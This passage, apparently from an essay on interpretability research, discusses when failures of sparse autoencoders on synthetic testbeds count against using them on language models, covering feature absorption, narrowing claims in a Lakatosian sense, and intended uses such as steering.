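If a testbed doesn't meet the conditions a method was designed for, failure there doesn't refute the claim that the method works under those conditions. But this defense doesn't justify using the method to explain trained models if they don't meet those conditions either.

Whether blaming the testbed is justified depends on whether the assumption it breaks holds in language models. An SAE's failure on a compiled model without superposition is weak evidence about its use on language models, which researchers think have plenty of superposition. Failure on hierarchical features is stronger evidence, because language models almost certainly have concepts that occur only within broader ones, and researchers have found absorption in published SAEs. The SAE's developers could reply that they designed it for features that fire independently, and they might be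 right about their original claim, but they would be conceding that the method is unreliable where people use it.

Belief in a method's claim can be much higher than the chance that the method works on a language model. Suppose researchers discover that a testbed broke one of the method's assumptions, and this restores their belief in the claim to 0.7. If they think there is a 0.8 chance that language models break the same assumption, and the method fails whenever the assumption is broken, the chance that it works on a language model is only $0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.14$.

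Developers can also protect a claim by narrowing it after each failure, for example by requiring that features be independent, then that they fire often, then that the dictionary be wide enough for all of them. Each version predicts less than the last, which Lakatos would call degenerating, and the final claim may be true but apply to no trained model.

Researchers can sometimes detect that a language model breaks a method's assumptions without knowing the model's features. For example, absorption leaves a recognisable pattern, and SAE decoder directions become more alike when L0 is too low. But it is often unclear which assumptions a model breaks, as with the number of features in Gemma-2-2b, and this is a good reason for caution about counting these failures against a method's use.

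A testbed may also break an assumption much more severely than a language model does, as the overlap in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data probably does. Researchers can increase the overlap in steps to find where the method starts to fail. If the plausible range for language models is well below that point, the failure matters little for using the method on them.

A failure also counts only against uses that need the property the method lacks. An SAE with a shuffled decoder is useless for steering but can still find texts about a concept. Researchers who report that a method failed should therefore state its intended use.

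A method with a known fault may still be the best one available. Lakatos thought that scientists should not abandon a theory until they have a better one, and similar reasoning applies to tools. When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, supervised methods are often better than SAEs, so the case for continuing with SAEs is weak. But supervised methods cannot look for features that nobody has thought to label. A researcher looking for such features may reasonably keep using an SAE despite feature absorption and feature hedging, provided they check each important finding in another way, such as by changing the activations and observing what the model does.
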